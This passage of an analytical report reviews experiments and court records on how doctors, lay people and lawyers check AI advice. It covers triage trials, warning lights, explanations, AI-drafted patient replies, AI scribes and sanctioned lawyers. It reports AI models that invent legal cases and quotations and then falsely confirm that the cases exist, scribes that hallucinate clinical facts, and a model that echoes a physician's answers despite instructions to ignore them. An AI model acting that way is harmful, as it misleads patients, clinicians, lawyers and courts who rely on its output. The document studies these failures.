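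Participants had no time limit, but the typical person finished the first experiment in just under 15 minutes, or at most about 45 seconds for each of the 18 cases and two attention checks. That is hardly enough time to read the question and the advice, let alone look up a statute. The ratings therefore show how people react to a first reading. People may act differently at home, or describe their behavior differently in a survey.

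GPT-4o's answers were shorter than the lawyers' but harder to read by a standard measure of text difficulty. Schneiders and colleagues suggest participants may have mistaken complexity for quality. In the medical study, by contrast, people found GPT-3's answers easier to understand than the doctors'. Lay readers may not always favour the same style, but they could not have judged the substance of the answers by their style in either study.

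### Leaving out facts and choosing the wrong answer

In a conversation, the user also decides what to tell the model. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,298 people in the United Kingdom each assessed one or two of ten medical scenarios as if they were the patient. They chose a level of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that influenced their choice. Three groups each used a different model, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines or trusted sites such as the NHS website.

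The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one while talking to a participant | Chose the right level of care when given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group was significantly better at naming conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times as high, which implies it succeeded in a little under half of cases. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the level of care.

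The first failure occurred when users described the symptoms to the model, before there was any advice to check. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full scenario, but in only about 69% of conversations with users. Bean and colleagues read 30 of these conversations, and in 16 the user's first message left out necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned further symptoms later.

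The models contributed to this failure too. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Neither could tell from her own conversation that a small change in wording could reverse the advice.

The second failure was in verification. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations but appeared in fewer than 34.5% of final answers, so the loss at this stage was at least as large as at the first. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, compared with about 34% if they had chosen at random from the models' suggestions.

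Some users judged the advice by its tone, including one who said that the AI "seemed pretty confident". Another seems to have withheld some information on purpose and checked the model's suggestions against it. This counts as verification, but it is risky because the model might need that information to give the right advice.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and newer models have since superseded the three they tested. A model that asks better questions could reduce the first failure. Better models could also reduce the second, because choosing is easier when most of the suggestions are right. Showing either improvement would require tests with real people. When the researchers replaced the participants with patients simulated by GPT-4o, these named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people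 would find difficult.

### Stakes, urgency and the chance to ask a professional

None of these participants risked their own health or home, so it is unclear whether people would do better or worse outside the laboratory. People with more at stake might check more carefully, as the maze participants did for a higher bonus. But a real patient may be frightened or in pain, and a tenant may have to respond by the next day. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that they left out urgency and stress.

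Participants also could not ask a doctor or lawyer about the advice before answering. In ordinary life, asking a professional may be the best check a lay person has, but the advice itself can affect whether she does so. If an AI system wrongly tells her that a mole is melanoma, she will probably see a doctor, who can correct the mistake. She may not make an appointment if it wrongly tells her that a melanoma is harmless.

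In Bean and colleagues' study, every group, with or without a model, tended to choose less urgent care than the doctors recommended. A professional is least likely to catch this kind of error, because the patient stays at home. Similarly, a tenant who believes a chatbot's false claim that she has no defence against eviction has little reason to look for a lawyer before the hearing.

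## Experiments that change what the checker is shown

A hospital can change what a doctor sees on her screen even when it can't give her more time. By the cost-benefit rule, a useful change would show her which advice is most likely to be wrong, make errors easier to recognise, or make checking quicker. A change that only prompts her to think harder takes extra time, and she may skip another check to make up for it.

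### A traffic light beside the advice

In June 2026, Qazi, Ali and colleagues published a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Planted errors had lowered physicians' scores in their first trial, and the second tested a warning against such errors. In it, 72 physicians with training in AI assessed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets and a coloured light for each case.

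According to the trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the advice, and the average of the three ratings sets the colour of the light. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical datasets, orange if it is at or above that figure but below 100%, and green only if it is 100%.

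Suppose ChatGPT's accuracy is 85%. If two models rate a piece of advice at 95% and 90% but the third detects an error and rates it at 40%, the average is 75% and the light is red. If all three miss the error and rate the advice at 95%, 92% and 89%, the average is 92% and the light is orange, as it would be for sound advice with the same ratings. If all three rate the wrong advice at 100%, the light is green.

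Shared errors are probably more common in practice than they were in the trial. One of the three raters, GPT-5.1, belongs to the same model family as the system that wrote the advice. In the trial, it rated mistakes that people had inserted. A model may be worse at detecting its own mistakes, and other models with similar training may miss them too.

The physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This average covers all six cases, so if the cues made no difference when the advice was sound, they raised scores by about 15 points on the three cases with flawed advice.

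The result shows that an informative warning helps, but it doesn't show that physicians examined the advice more closely. A physician who sees a red light can ignore the advice and write down her own diagnosis, which may be easier than working out what is wrong with the advice. This protects her only when the light is correct. To find out which happened, researchers could show another group lights with random colours. If that group also improved, the warnings would have made people more careful in general. The trial also showed physicians the light and the accuracy figure together, so it can't separate their effects.

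Red lights would also be less reliable in a clinic, where much less of the advice is wrong than in the trial. Suppose 90% of wrong advice and 10% of sound advice get a red light. If half of the advice is wrong, as in the trial, nine out of ten red lights mark wrong advice, but if only 5% is wrong, about one in three does. Physicians may then start to dismiss the warnings. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions this problem, known as alert fatigue, in its discussion of designs meant to make people think.

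Even so, the light suits a doctor who is short of time, because it takes a second to read and shows her which drafts to check first. With twenty drafts and the same invented figures, about three would get a red light. Those three would contain 90% of the errors on average, compared with 15% for three drafts chosen at random. Qazi and colleagues have not tested this under time pressure. Their sessions allowed about 75 minutes for the six cases.

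### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

Unlike a warning light, an explanation gives reasons, which might let a physician find the error herself. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested this with 101 radiologists in the United States in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and one or two scans, with no upper time limit. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice as a brief answer, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

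| Advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Share of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 75% | +5.0 points | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first item) | +2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was correct. Only step-by-step reasoning produced a statistically significant gain over no AI, and this gain was also significantly larger than the gain from the brief answer.

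Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw the brief answer. They also followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning was wrong (94.0%) than when it was right (90.8%), so they don't seem to have judged a diagnosis mainly by its reasoning.

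Part of the benefit came from better advice. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when asked to reason step by step, compared with 15 when it gave the brief answer. Radiologists usually followed correct advice, so the extra correct case could account for up to about 4.5 points of the 7.2-point difference between the two groups.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in two ways. Reasoning still did better after they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4 was right. It was not significantly better when they compared only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, but they note that this comparison leaves out the cases where AI support made the most difference.

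The list of five diagnoses did worst at protecting radiologists from errors, although doctors are trained to consider several diagnoses. GPT-4's first suggestion was wrong in seven cases, and the right answer was second in three of them. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from thinking of anything else. If radiologists read from the top and stopped at the first plausible diagnosis, known as satisficing, that would also explain the result.

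### Why primary care physicians did best without an explanation

Xu and colleagues found the opposite among primary care physicians judging skin conditions, whose accuracy rose more with a diagnosis alone than with a written explanation. That difference was not statistically significant, so the two experiments may not conflict.

Specialist knowledge could explain the different results. The radiologists had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience and were working in their own field, while the primary care physicians rarely named the right skin condition unaided. But extra expertise made little difference within radiology, where the AI's reasoning helped both general radiologists and subspecialists working on cases from their own area. Giving the same scans to doctors who are not radiologists would be a better test.

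The two experiments also produced their explanations differently. Xu and colleagues had a language model justify a diagnosis that another system had already made, so the explanation couldn't improve the advice. In the radiology experiment, GPT-4 produced the diagnosis and the reasoning together, and its diagnoses were more often right. This seems the most likely reason for the different results, because it could explain them even if the radiologists checked nothing.

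The tasks also gave readers different facts to check. A photograph of a rash comes with little else to compare an explanation against, but the radiology cases came with a short history. In one, a 59-year-old woman had a mass in an eye that had been blind for years, and scans showed many masses in her liver. GPT-4's reasoning listed these findings as support for a diagnosis of melanoma that had spread from the eye. A radiologist could confirm within seconds that the findings were in the history, but would need to know how eye melanomas behave to decide whether they supported the diagnosis.

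Longer explanations don't suit a busy clinic unless they save time on the check. The reasoning averaged 189 words and the brief answer 63. At 240 words a minute, the extra words take about half a minute per case to read, or ten minutes for twenty cases. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for decision time and the length of the advice and answers, the gain over no AI fell from 12.2 points to 4.6. Some of the benefit may therefore depend on spending longer with each case, though the adjustment is hard to interpret because the reasoning takes time to read.

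### Contradictions and source links

Some explanations contain an error that anyone can find. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 US adults eight difficult factual questions each. Each question came with an answer from a fictitious AI system, and half of these answers were wrong. One wrong answer stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at just under half.

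People accepted a wrong answer 83.3% of the time when its explanation was consistent and 69.7% of the time when it contradicted itself. Noticing a contradiction is review rather than verification, because the reader compares the text only with itself. It takes about as little effort as a check can, yet people shown a contradictory explanation still usually accepted the wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues also varied whether the answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, or both. The table shows how often participants answered correctly.

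| What came with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Links helped in both cases, but most of their benefit against wrong answers disappeared when the answer also came with an explanation. Most chatbots give an explanation by default, so the last row is closest to ordinary use.

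Participants opened at least one link for 26% of the answers that had links. Of the 308 people, 189 never opened any, while 45 opened at least one every time. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. But the people who opened links may have been more careful to begin with. The table gives better evidence that links help, because the researchers controlled which answers had links.

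The linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but people still missed 63% of the wrong answers after opening a page. Lyell and colleagues also saw students open the right page of a drug reference and still prescribe the dangerous drug.

Links also made people more confident in wrong answers. When a wrong answer came without an explanation, links raised average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. Several participants wrote that having sources made an answer more credible. A hallucinated citation may have the same effect, since it looks like a real source to anyone who doesn't open it.

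A link makes checking quicker because the reader doesn't have to search for the source, but they still have to read it. Participants spent an average of 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a link and 1.1 minutes when they didn't. For a lawyer, a link to the first page of a judgment would save little time in working out what the court held. A link to the exact passage would save more, though she might miss a qualification elsewhere in the judgment. Kim and colleagues did not vary the time available, so it is unknown whether people in a hurry would open even fewer links.

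### Answering before seeing the advice

Another approach is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. This is one of several designs called cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt a quick judgement in the hope of prompting a more careful one. The idea came from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" have the same purpose.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos ran an early test with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants answered before seeing its advice and could then revise their choice, some waited 30 seconds for the advice, and others saw it only if they clicked a button.

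When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people using these three designs followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the advice and an explanation immediately. They found the right ingredient in 27% of these cases, compared with 8% for people who saw the advice immediately and 49% for people with no AI. The designs therefore undid only part of the harm. The three did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than waiting.

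Accuracy across all the meals was about the same with the forcing designs (57%) and with immediate advice (56%). Vasconcelos and colleagues note that the designs also reduced reliance on correct advice. Doctors who answer first could also catch more errors without making fewer mistakes overall.

Participants also rated the designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. Across the experiment, people who liked or trusted their version of the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A hospital that chose software by user satisfaction might therefore pick a version whose users miss more of the AI's errors.

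In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who enjoy demanding mental work benefited most from forcing designs. Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who enjoy demanding mental work less.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared showing physicians the AI's opinion before and after they gave their own answers. The trial involved 70 physicians and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its diagnoses with theirs. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82% after revising their answers, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, those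 who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher, which was statistically significant.

That result doesn't show that seeing AI advice first is safe. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored close to 90%, so physicians had much to gain from following it. Answering first also took longer. After the researchers excluded six participants who did not follow the instructions, physicians who answered first spent 723 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the others. Answering first did not reduce physicians' enjoyment of the tool in this trial, since 98% of those who answered first enjoyed working with it, as did 96% of the others. But they had all volunteered for a study of AI and may already have liked using it.

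Everett and colleagues also found an unexpected problem with letting the physician go first. When physicians pasted their answers into the system, the AI's list contained all three of their diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. This happened despite instructions for the model to disregard what the physician had written. A physician may therefore mistake the AI's agreement for independent confirmation when the model has partly copied her answer. Software could avoid this by generating the AI's answer before giving the model the physician's.

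In Swaroop and colleagues' timed puzzles, people who answered before seeing the AI's answer overrelied on it less than those who saw it from the start, but they took about a third longer. The method can therefore work under time pressure, but only if people have the extra time. If a doctor needed 30 seconds to note her own view of each message before reading the AI's draft reply, twenty drafts would take ten minutes longer.

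Swaroop and colleagues also ran an exploratory analysis to find out who benefits from the extra time that answering first takes. They split participants into those who overrelied more on the AI and those who overrelied less. Under time pressure, answering before they saw the AI's answer made the first group more accurate on hard puzzles. The second group was usually faster when they saw the AI's answer first, and about as accurate. People's tendency to overrely in the first half of the session predicted their behaviour in the second, so software could in principle identify early on who should answer first. To do that in a clinic, it would need some advice that the hospital already knew was wrong.

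## Records of AI drafts and advice in clinics

In an ordinary clinic, unlike in an experiment, nobody has marked which AI advice is wrong, so researchers study logs from the record software. From these they can tell whether a doctor clicked "Start with Draft", how many seconds passed before she sent her reply, and how much of the draft's wording she kept.

These records don't show whether a clinician verified the AI's draft. She may have sent it unedited because she checked it against the test results and found it correct, or because she never checked. If she edited it, she may have rewritten the greeting but left a wrong dose in place. Even if she wrote her own reply, she may have read the draft first and borrowed an idea from it.

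### Drafted replies to patients

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, most of them simulations. In one simulation with 100 invented messages from cancer patients, about 7% of the AI drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death.

Staff in the live pilots used only a minority of the drafts, 12% in one pilot and 20% in another. In a third, use rose from 17.5% to 35.8% at a follow-up that also included nurses, but staff sent only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. Clinicians clearly weren't approving every draft, but they weren't necessarily checking them either, since a doctor can reject a draft for its tone within seconds. Some physicians complained that the drafts were too nice and suggested appointments too readily.

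The most detailed logs come from New York, where *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 healthcare staff for ten months. The staff started from the AI's draft 19.4% of the time. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, the median reply time was 331 seconds with a draft and 355 seconds without one, a difference of about 7%.

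Staff chose which drafts to use, so those messages may have been easier to answer. The 24-second difference also doesn't show that staff checked less, since typing 16 fewer words at 40 words a minute could account for all of it.

The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. The researchers couldn't be certain whether staff read the drafts they didn't use. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* quotes their estimate that reading both the draft and the message takes 135% longer than reading the message alone. Suppose a doctor gets 100 messages that take 20 seconds each to read. At the New York rates, she answers 20 and starts from the draft in about four, which saves her 96 seconds. Each draft takes another 27 seconds to read, so she loses all of that time if she reads four drafts she doesn't use.

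Clinicians at a Dutch hospital were more willing to use AI drafts. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports that they started from the draft for 58% of messages, and that those who used more than a tenth of a draft kept about 86% of it. They wrote faster but read for longer before acting, and spent about as much time in the inbox overall. They could have spent the extra reading time checking the drafts, or just reading long drafts slowly.

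Drafts may still make the work feel easier. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* describes the pilot with 20% use, in which staff reported less strain and exhaustion even though their reading, writing and reply times had not changed.

### What the Dartmouth analysis measured

Researchers from Dartmouth College presented a much larger study, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, in July 2026. It drew on 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians. The researchers used about 144,000 of these to train models and tested drafts on three sets of 300, 100 and 300 messages. No clinician edited a draft, so the study did not measure editing time. Dartmouth's press release, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, warns that physicians may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own. It also describes the patient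 portal as using AI drafts, but the hospital had not adopted them for live messages.

The researchers used software to measure how much a model's draft reply overlapped, sentence by sentence, with the reply a clinician had written. With the best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 20% of the draft matched the clinician's reply and could stay, and the draft covered 43% of what the clinician had written. The researchers combined these figures into a score of 0.26, which they interpret as 26% fewer edits.

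One clinician's reply also scored low, at 0.24, when used as the draft for another clinician. Clinicians answer the same message very differently, so a draft that a doctor would largely rewrite isn't necessarily wrong.

In the same comparison, clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special instructions did so in 2% of their drafts. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies. In an example from the press release, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux was worried about constant nausea. The AI suggested adjusting her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

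### Reviewing notes of visits

When a doctor reviews an AI-written note of a visit, she can compare it with her own memory of the conversation. *For the record* cites the best evidence that review works, a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But those errors came from older speech-recognition software, and the paper doesn't specify who reviewed the notes. Someone employed to correct transcripts may have more time for review than a doctor between patients.

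When speech recognition gets a word wrong, the sentence often becomes nonsense, which a reader will notice. But the result can still make sense, as when one system changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. A language model can instead write a sensible sentence about something nobody said, or leave out something the patient did say.

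*For the record* reports that 1.47% of sentences in the notes were hallucinated and 3.45% of sentences in the transcripts were wrongly left out of the notes. Of the hallucinations, 44% could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. Omissions are therefore less dangerous on average, but they are more likely to go uncorrected because the doctor has to remember what is missing.

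*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe, software that listens to a visit and drafts the note. The physicians rated 356 drafts and found omissions in 18% and hallucinations in 11.5%. They judged that 5.3% of the drafts contained an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected. One draft stated that a patient had diabetes when she did not, and another left out a patient's account of weight loss and fatigue.

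The physicians had agreed to look for errors, so they may have been more alert than usual. They typically rated a draft about four hours after the visit, and could not report an omission if they had also forgotten the missing detail.

The software company also supplied editing figures for 960 notes from the pilot. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited. Of the rated drafts, 68% had no faults, so the physicians may have checked every draft and left only the sound ones unedited. But if the unedited drafts were as likely to be faulty as the rated ones, about eight of the 143 contained a potentially serious error. The researchers did not link the ratings to the edits, so the number of unedited notes with errors is unknown.

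The amount of editing is a poor measure of checking. Individual physicians in the pilot changed between 1.9% and 69.3% of the words on average, and much of that variation probably reflects personal taste. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) also found that editing varied widely, especially in the part of the note that describes the patient's illness. Clinicians typically removed both everyday words and medical terms from that part, which suggests that they were mostly shortening it.

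*Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that clinicians who replaced wording in AI drafts added expressions of uncertainty more often than they removed them. A doctor who changes "has" to "may have" has probably compared the draft with her own judgement. But editing doesn't guarantee a better note. In simulated consultations reported in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), doctors often edited an AI system's notes, but independent raters found no statistically significant improvement in the diagnoses or treatment plans.

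Taylor and colleagues counted errors in drafts, not in the notes physicians signed. Sorin and Klang (2026) argue in *AI Scribe Safety* that researchers should keep tracking errors after a note is signed, because later notes, referrals and other AI systems may reuse them. If a note omits a patient's breathlessness, the next doctor may never learn that the patient mentioned it.

Such a study would have to judge the draft and the signed note by the same standard. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three AI scribes and found a verified failure in 28% to 97% of sampled notes, depending on the standard. When they changed only the instructions to the AI reviewers, the share of suspected errors that the reviewers confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Combining the error rate for drafts from one study with the rate for signed notes from another could therefore produce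 almost any miss rate.

### Alerts during visits in Nairobi

At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, an AI system checks clinicians' work instead of writing drafts for them to check. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied the system over nearly 40,000 visits, with funding from OpenAI, which also helped analyse the results.

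Whenever a clinician finishes a key part of the patient's record, OpenAI's GPT-4o reviews it and returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red alert opens on the screen and she has to acknowledge it, but she can keep her decision. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians at each clinic access to the alerts. For the other half, the software ran without showing alerts, so the researchers could see which ones those clinicians would have received.

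At first the alerts made little difference, and between 35% and 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. Some alerts had been arriving too late to be useful, so Penda made the software faster. It also coached the clinicians and showed each one how they ranked against colleagues at resolving red alerts. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who did not.

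Independent physicians, who did not know which clinicians had seen alerts, rated a random sample of the visits. After the first month, clinicians with alerts made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (about 5.5 fewer per 100 visits) and 13% fewer treatment errors (about 7.2 fewer per 100 visits). Their median visit took 16.4 minutes, compared with 13.0 for clinicians without alerts. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to report feeling better afterwards.

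The next table shows how often the raters found an error, depending on the last signal the software gave. It includes signals that clinicians in the comparison group never saw.

| Part of the visit | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

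The raters found no error in more than half of the diagnoses that still had a red alert, so a clinician who overruled an alert may well have been right. They did find errors in about a fifth of the diagnoses and a third of the treatments with green signals, which a clinician who took green as approval would have missed. These figures are approximate because two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

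Penda's clinicians ignored many alerts at first and still left some unresolved after the coaching, so they were not simply deferring to the AI. But the share of unresolved alerts measures compliance rather than verification, because it falls whether a clinician accepts a correct alert or gives in to a wrong one. Penda was also encouraging clinicians to lower it. Errors decreased overall, so the alerts did more good than harm, but Korom and colleagues did not measure how often clinicians changed a correct decision because of a wrong alert.

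Ignoring alerts has risks too. During the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the software issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. It is unclear whether the clinician saw the alerts.

### A chatbot that interviews patients first

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested more directly for copying. Their randomised trial involved 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two busy hospitals in western China. Two thirds of the patients first spent about three and a half minutes with a chatbot, which asked about their symptoms and wrote a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The specialist read the report just before seeing the patient. Consultations lasted an average of 3.14 minutes when patients had used the chatbot on their own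 and 4.41 minutes when they had not.

To find out whether doctors had adopted the AI's conclusions, the researchers trained a program to distinguish 576 notes on patients who had used the chatbot from 300 notes on patients who had not. If doctors had copied from the reports, the first set should have looked different. The program's F1 score was 0.57 out of 1, about what a coin toss would score with this mix of notes. The researchers also found no significant differences between the two sets in the number of diagnoses, tests or treatments.

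Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt the AI's content. It is good evidence that they did not copy its wording, but the trial made copying difficult. To prevent copying, the researchers had doctors view the report on the patient's phone, and doctors read it for an average of 15 seconds. Between about a quarter and a third of the notes also lacked the history, diagnosis or tests that the researchers wanted to compare with the report.

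A doctor can also accept a diagnosis without copying any text. If the chatbot wrongly suggests bronchitis and she agrees, her note will look like any other note about bronchitis, so the program will detect nothing unusual. When doctors recorded a history, diagnosis or test, it differed from the AI's report at most about 8% of the time. This could mean the AI was usually right, the doctors followed it, or both. Of the 111 specialists, 63 named the suggested diagnoses among the chatbot's most valuable features, so the reports probably had some influence.

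### How the clinic compares with the laboratory

In Biro and colleagues' study, which used invented patients, physicians missed two thirds of the errors planted in AI drafts, and between 35% and 45% of them sent each faulty draft unedited. In the live pilot that tracked editing, staff sent 2.6% of all drafts with little or no editing. Some of this difference may be due to the quality of the drafts, since early systems knew little about the patient and often got the tone wrong. Doctors may also take more care with their own patients than with invented ones.

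When doctors use fewer AI drafts, fewer errors reach patients, even if doctors are no better at spotting errors at work. Suppose 100 drafts each contain a serious error. If doctors start from 20 of them and miss two thirds of the errors, about 13 errors reach patients. If they start from 58, the rate of use at the Dutch hospital, about 39 do. This assumes that doctors are as likely to use a faulty draft as a sound one, and that those who write their own reply don't make the same mistake. As drafts improve, fewer will be wrong, but doctors will probably use a larger share of them, including the wrong ones.

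Reviewers of dictated notes left only about one in eight clinically significant errors uncorrected, a far smaller share than Biro's physicians did. However, they were mostly looking for misheard words, whereas one of Biro's drafts did not identify a diabetic emergency. The dictation result is a reasonable guide to how well people correct transcripts. Biro's laboratory result is a better guide to how well they correct a fluent reply that omits a diagnosis, even though it comes from only 20 physicians and four errors.

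## Court records of unchecked AI citations

Court orders describe skipped checks in more detail than clinical logs do, because a judge who finds a false citation can order the lawyer to explain, sometimes under oath, how it got into the brief. Logs from a hospital's software record what a doctor clicked but not why. However, the court orders cover only people whose false citations were caught.

### What counted as confirmation in Mata v. Avianca

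P. Kevin Castel (2023), a federal judge in New York, issued the best-known of these orders in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* Roberto Mata sued Avianca, claiming that a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. The airline said he had sued too late, and his lawyers argued that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit. Steven Schwartz researched and wrote their response, but his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court.

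Schwartz's firm had a research subscription with limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT. He asked it only to support his position, first by arguing that the bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing, then by providing case law, then by showing him more cases. ChatGPT supplied six cases that do not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*.

Schwartz did check a little. He found two of ChatGPT's cases in his firm's database but could not find *Varghese*. He testified that he thought it might be unpublished or hard to access, since it never occurred to him that ChatGPT could make up a case. Under the cost-benefit rule, someone who sees no chance that a case is invented has no reason to check whether it is. Castel did not fully believe Schwartz, because by then the airline had told the court that it couldn't find the cases either.

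LoDuca read the document for "flow" and grammar but did not look up any of the cases it cited. He trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years. The court had given them an extra month, and LoDuca filed two days before the new deadline, so neither man was short of time.

Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It answered that the case existed and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, commercial databases his firm did not subscribe to. He first gave this exchange as a reason for trusting the cases. He later said he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the answer was false. Castel treated the shifting explanations as evidence of bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm.

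Asking the same model again does not verify a citation, because both answers come from the same source. Suppose 20% of a model's citations are fake, and that when asked, it confirms 98% of the real ones and 95% of the fakes. A "yes" lowers the chance that a case is fake only from 20% to 19.5%. If a lawyer then searches a database that holds 95% of real cases and doesn't find the case, the chance rises to 83%. If the database holds only half of real cases, the chance rises to just 33%, so a lawyer with a poor subscription can more easily dismiss a failed search.

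A model's corrections to its own errors also need checking. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose law clerk caught invented quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

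### Lawyers who blamed lack of time

Gurpreet Kaur faced deportation to India after immigration officers caught her near the Canadian border. Her lawyer, Dennis Desmarais, had at most five days to write an additional brief the court had requested, and he lost three of them to a respiratory infection. He drafted the brief with Claude Sonnet 4 and signed it without checking any of the quotations. In *Kaur v. Desso* (2025), Judge Anne Nardacci identified four quotations that do not appear in the Supreme Court decisions he cited. The decisions are real, so confirming that they existed would not have exposed the false quotations.

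Desmarais admitted he had known that AI tools invent quotations. He had considered asking for more time but suspected the court would disapprove, since his own client had asked for urgent relief. Nardacci replied that he could have requested a short extension. She had also already barred the deportation temporarily, which made it less imminent.

The government's lawyers pointed out the false quotations on June 20, and Desmarais did nothing until Nardacci questioned him on June 24. She found that he had acted in bad faith because he had at least consciously avoided learning the truth. She set the fine at $1,000, below the usual range of $1,500 to $15,000, because of the emergency, his illness, his immediate confession and his enrolment in a course on AI.

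Felipe Millan filed a brief for a client in immigration detention in *Dehghani v. Castro* (2025). The US District Court for the District of New Mexico made him appear in person to explain why it should not sanction him or dismiss his client's petition. A week later, the court issued an order on sanctions and other disciplinary action. *Who Checks the Citations?*, the Princeton study of legal citations, lists his reply to the court among those in which lawyers cited a lack of time for careful checking.

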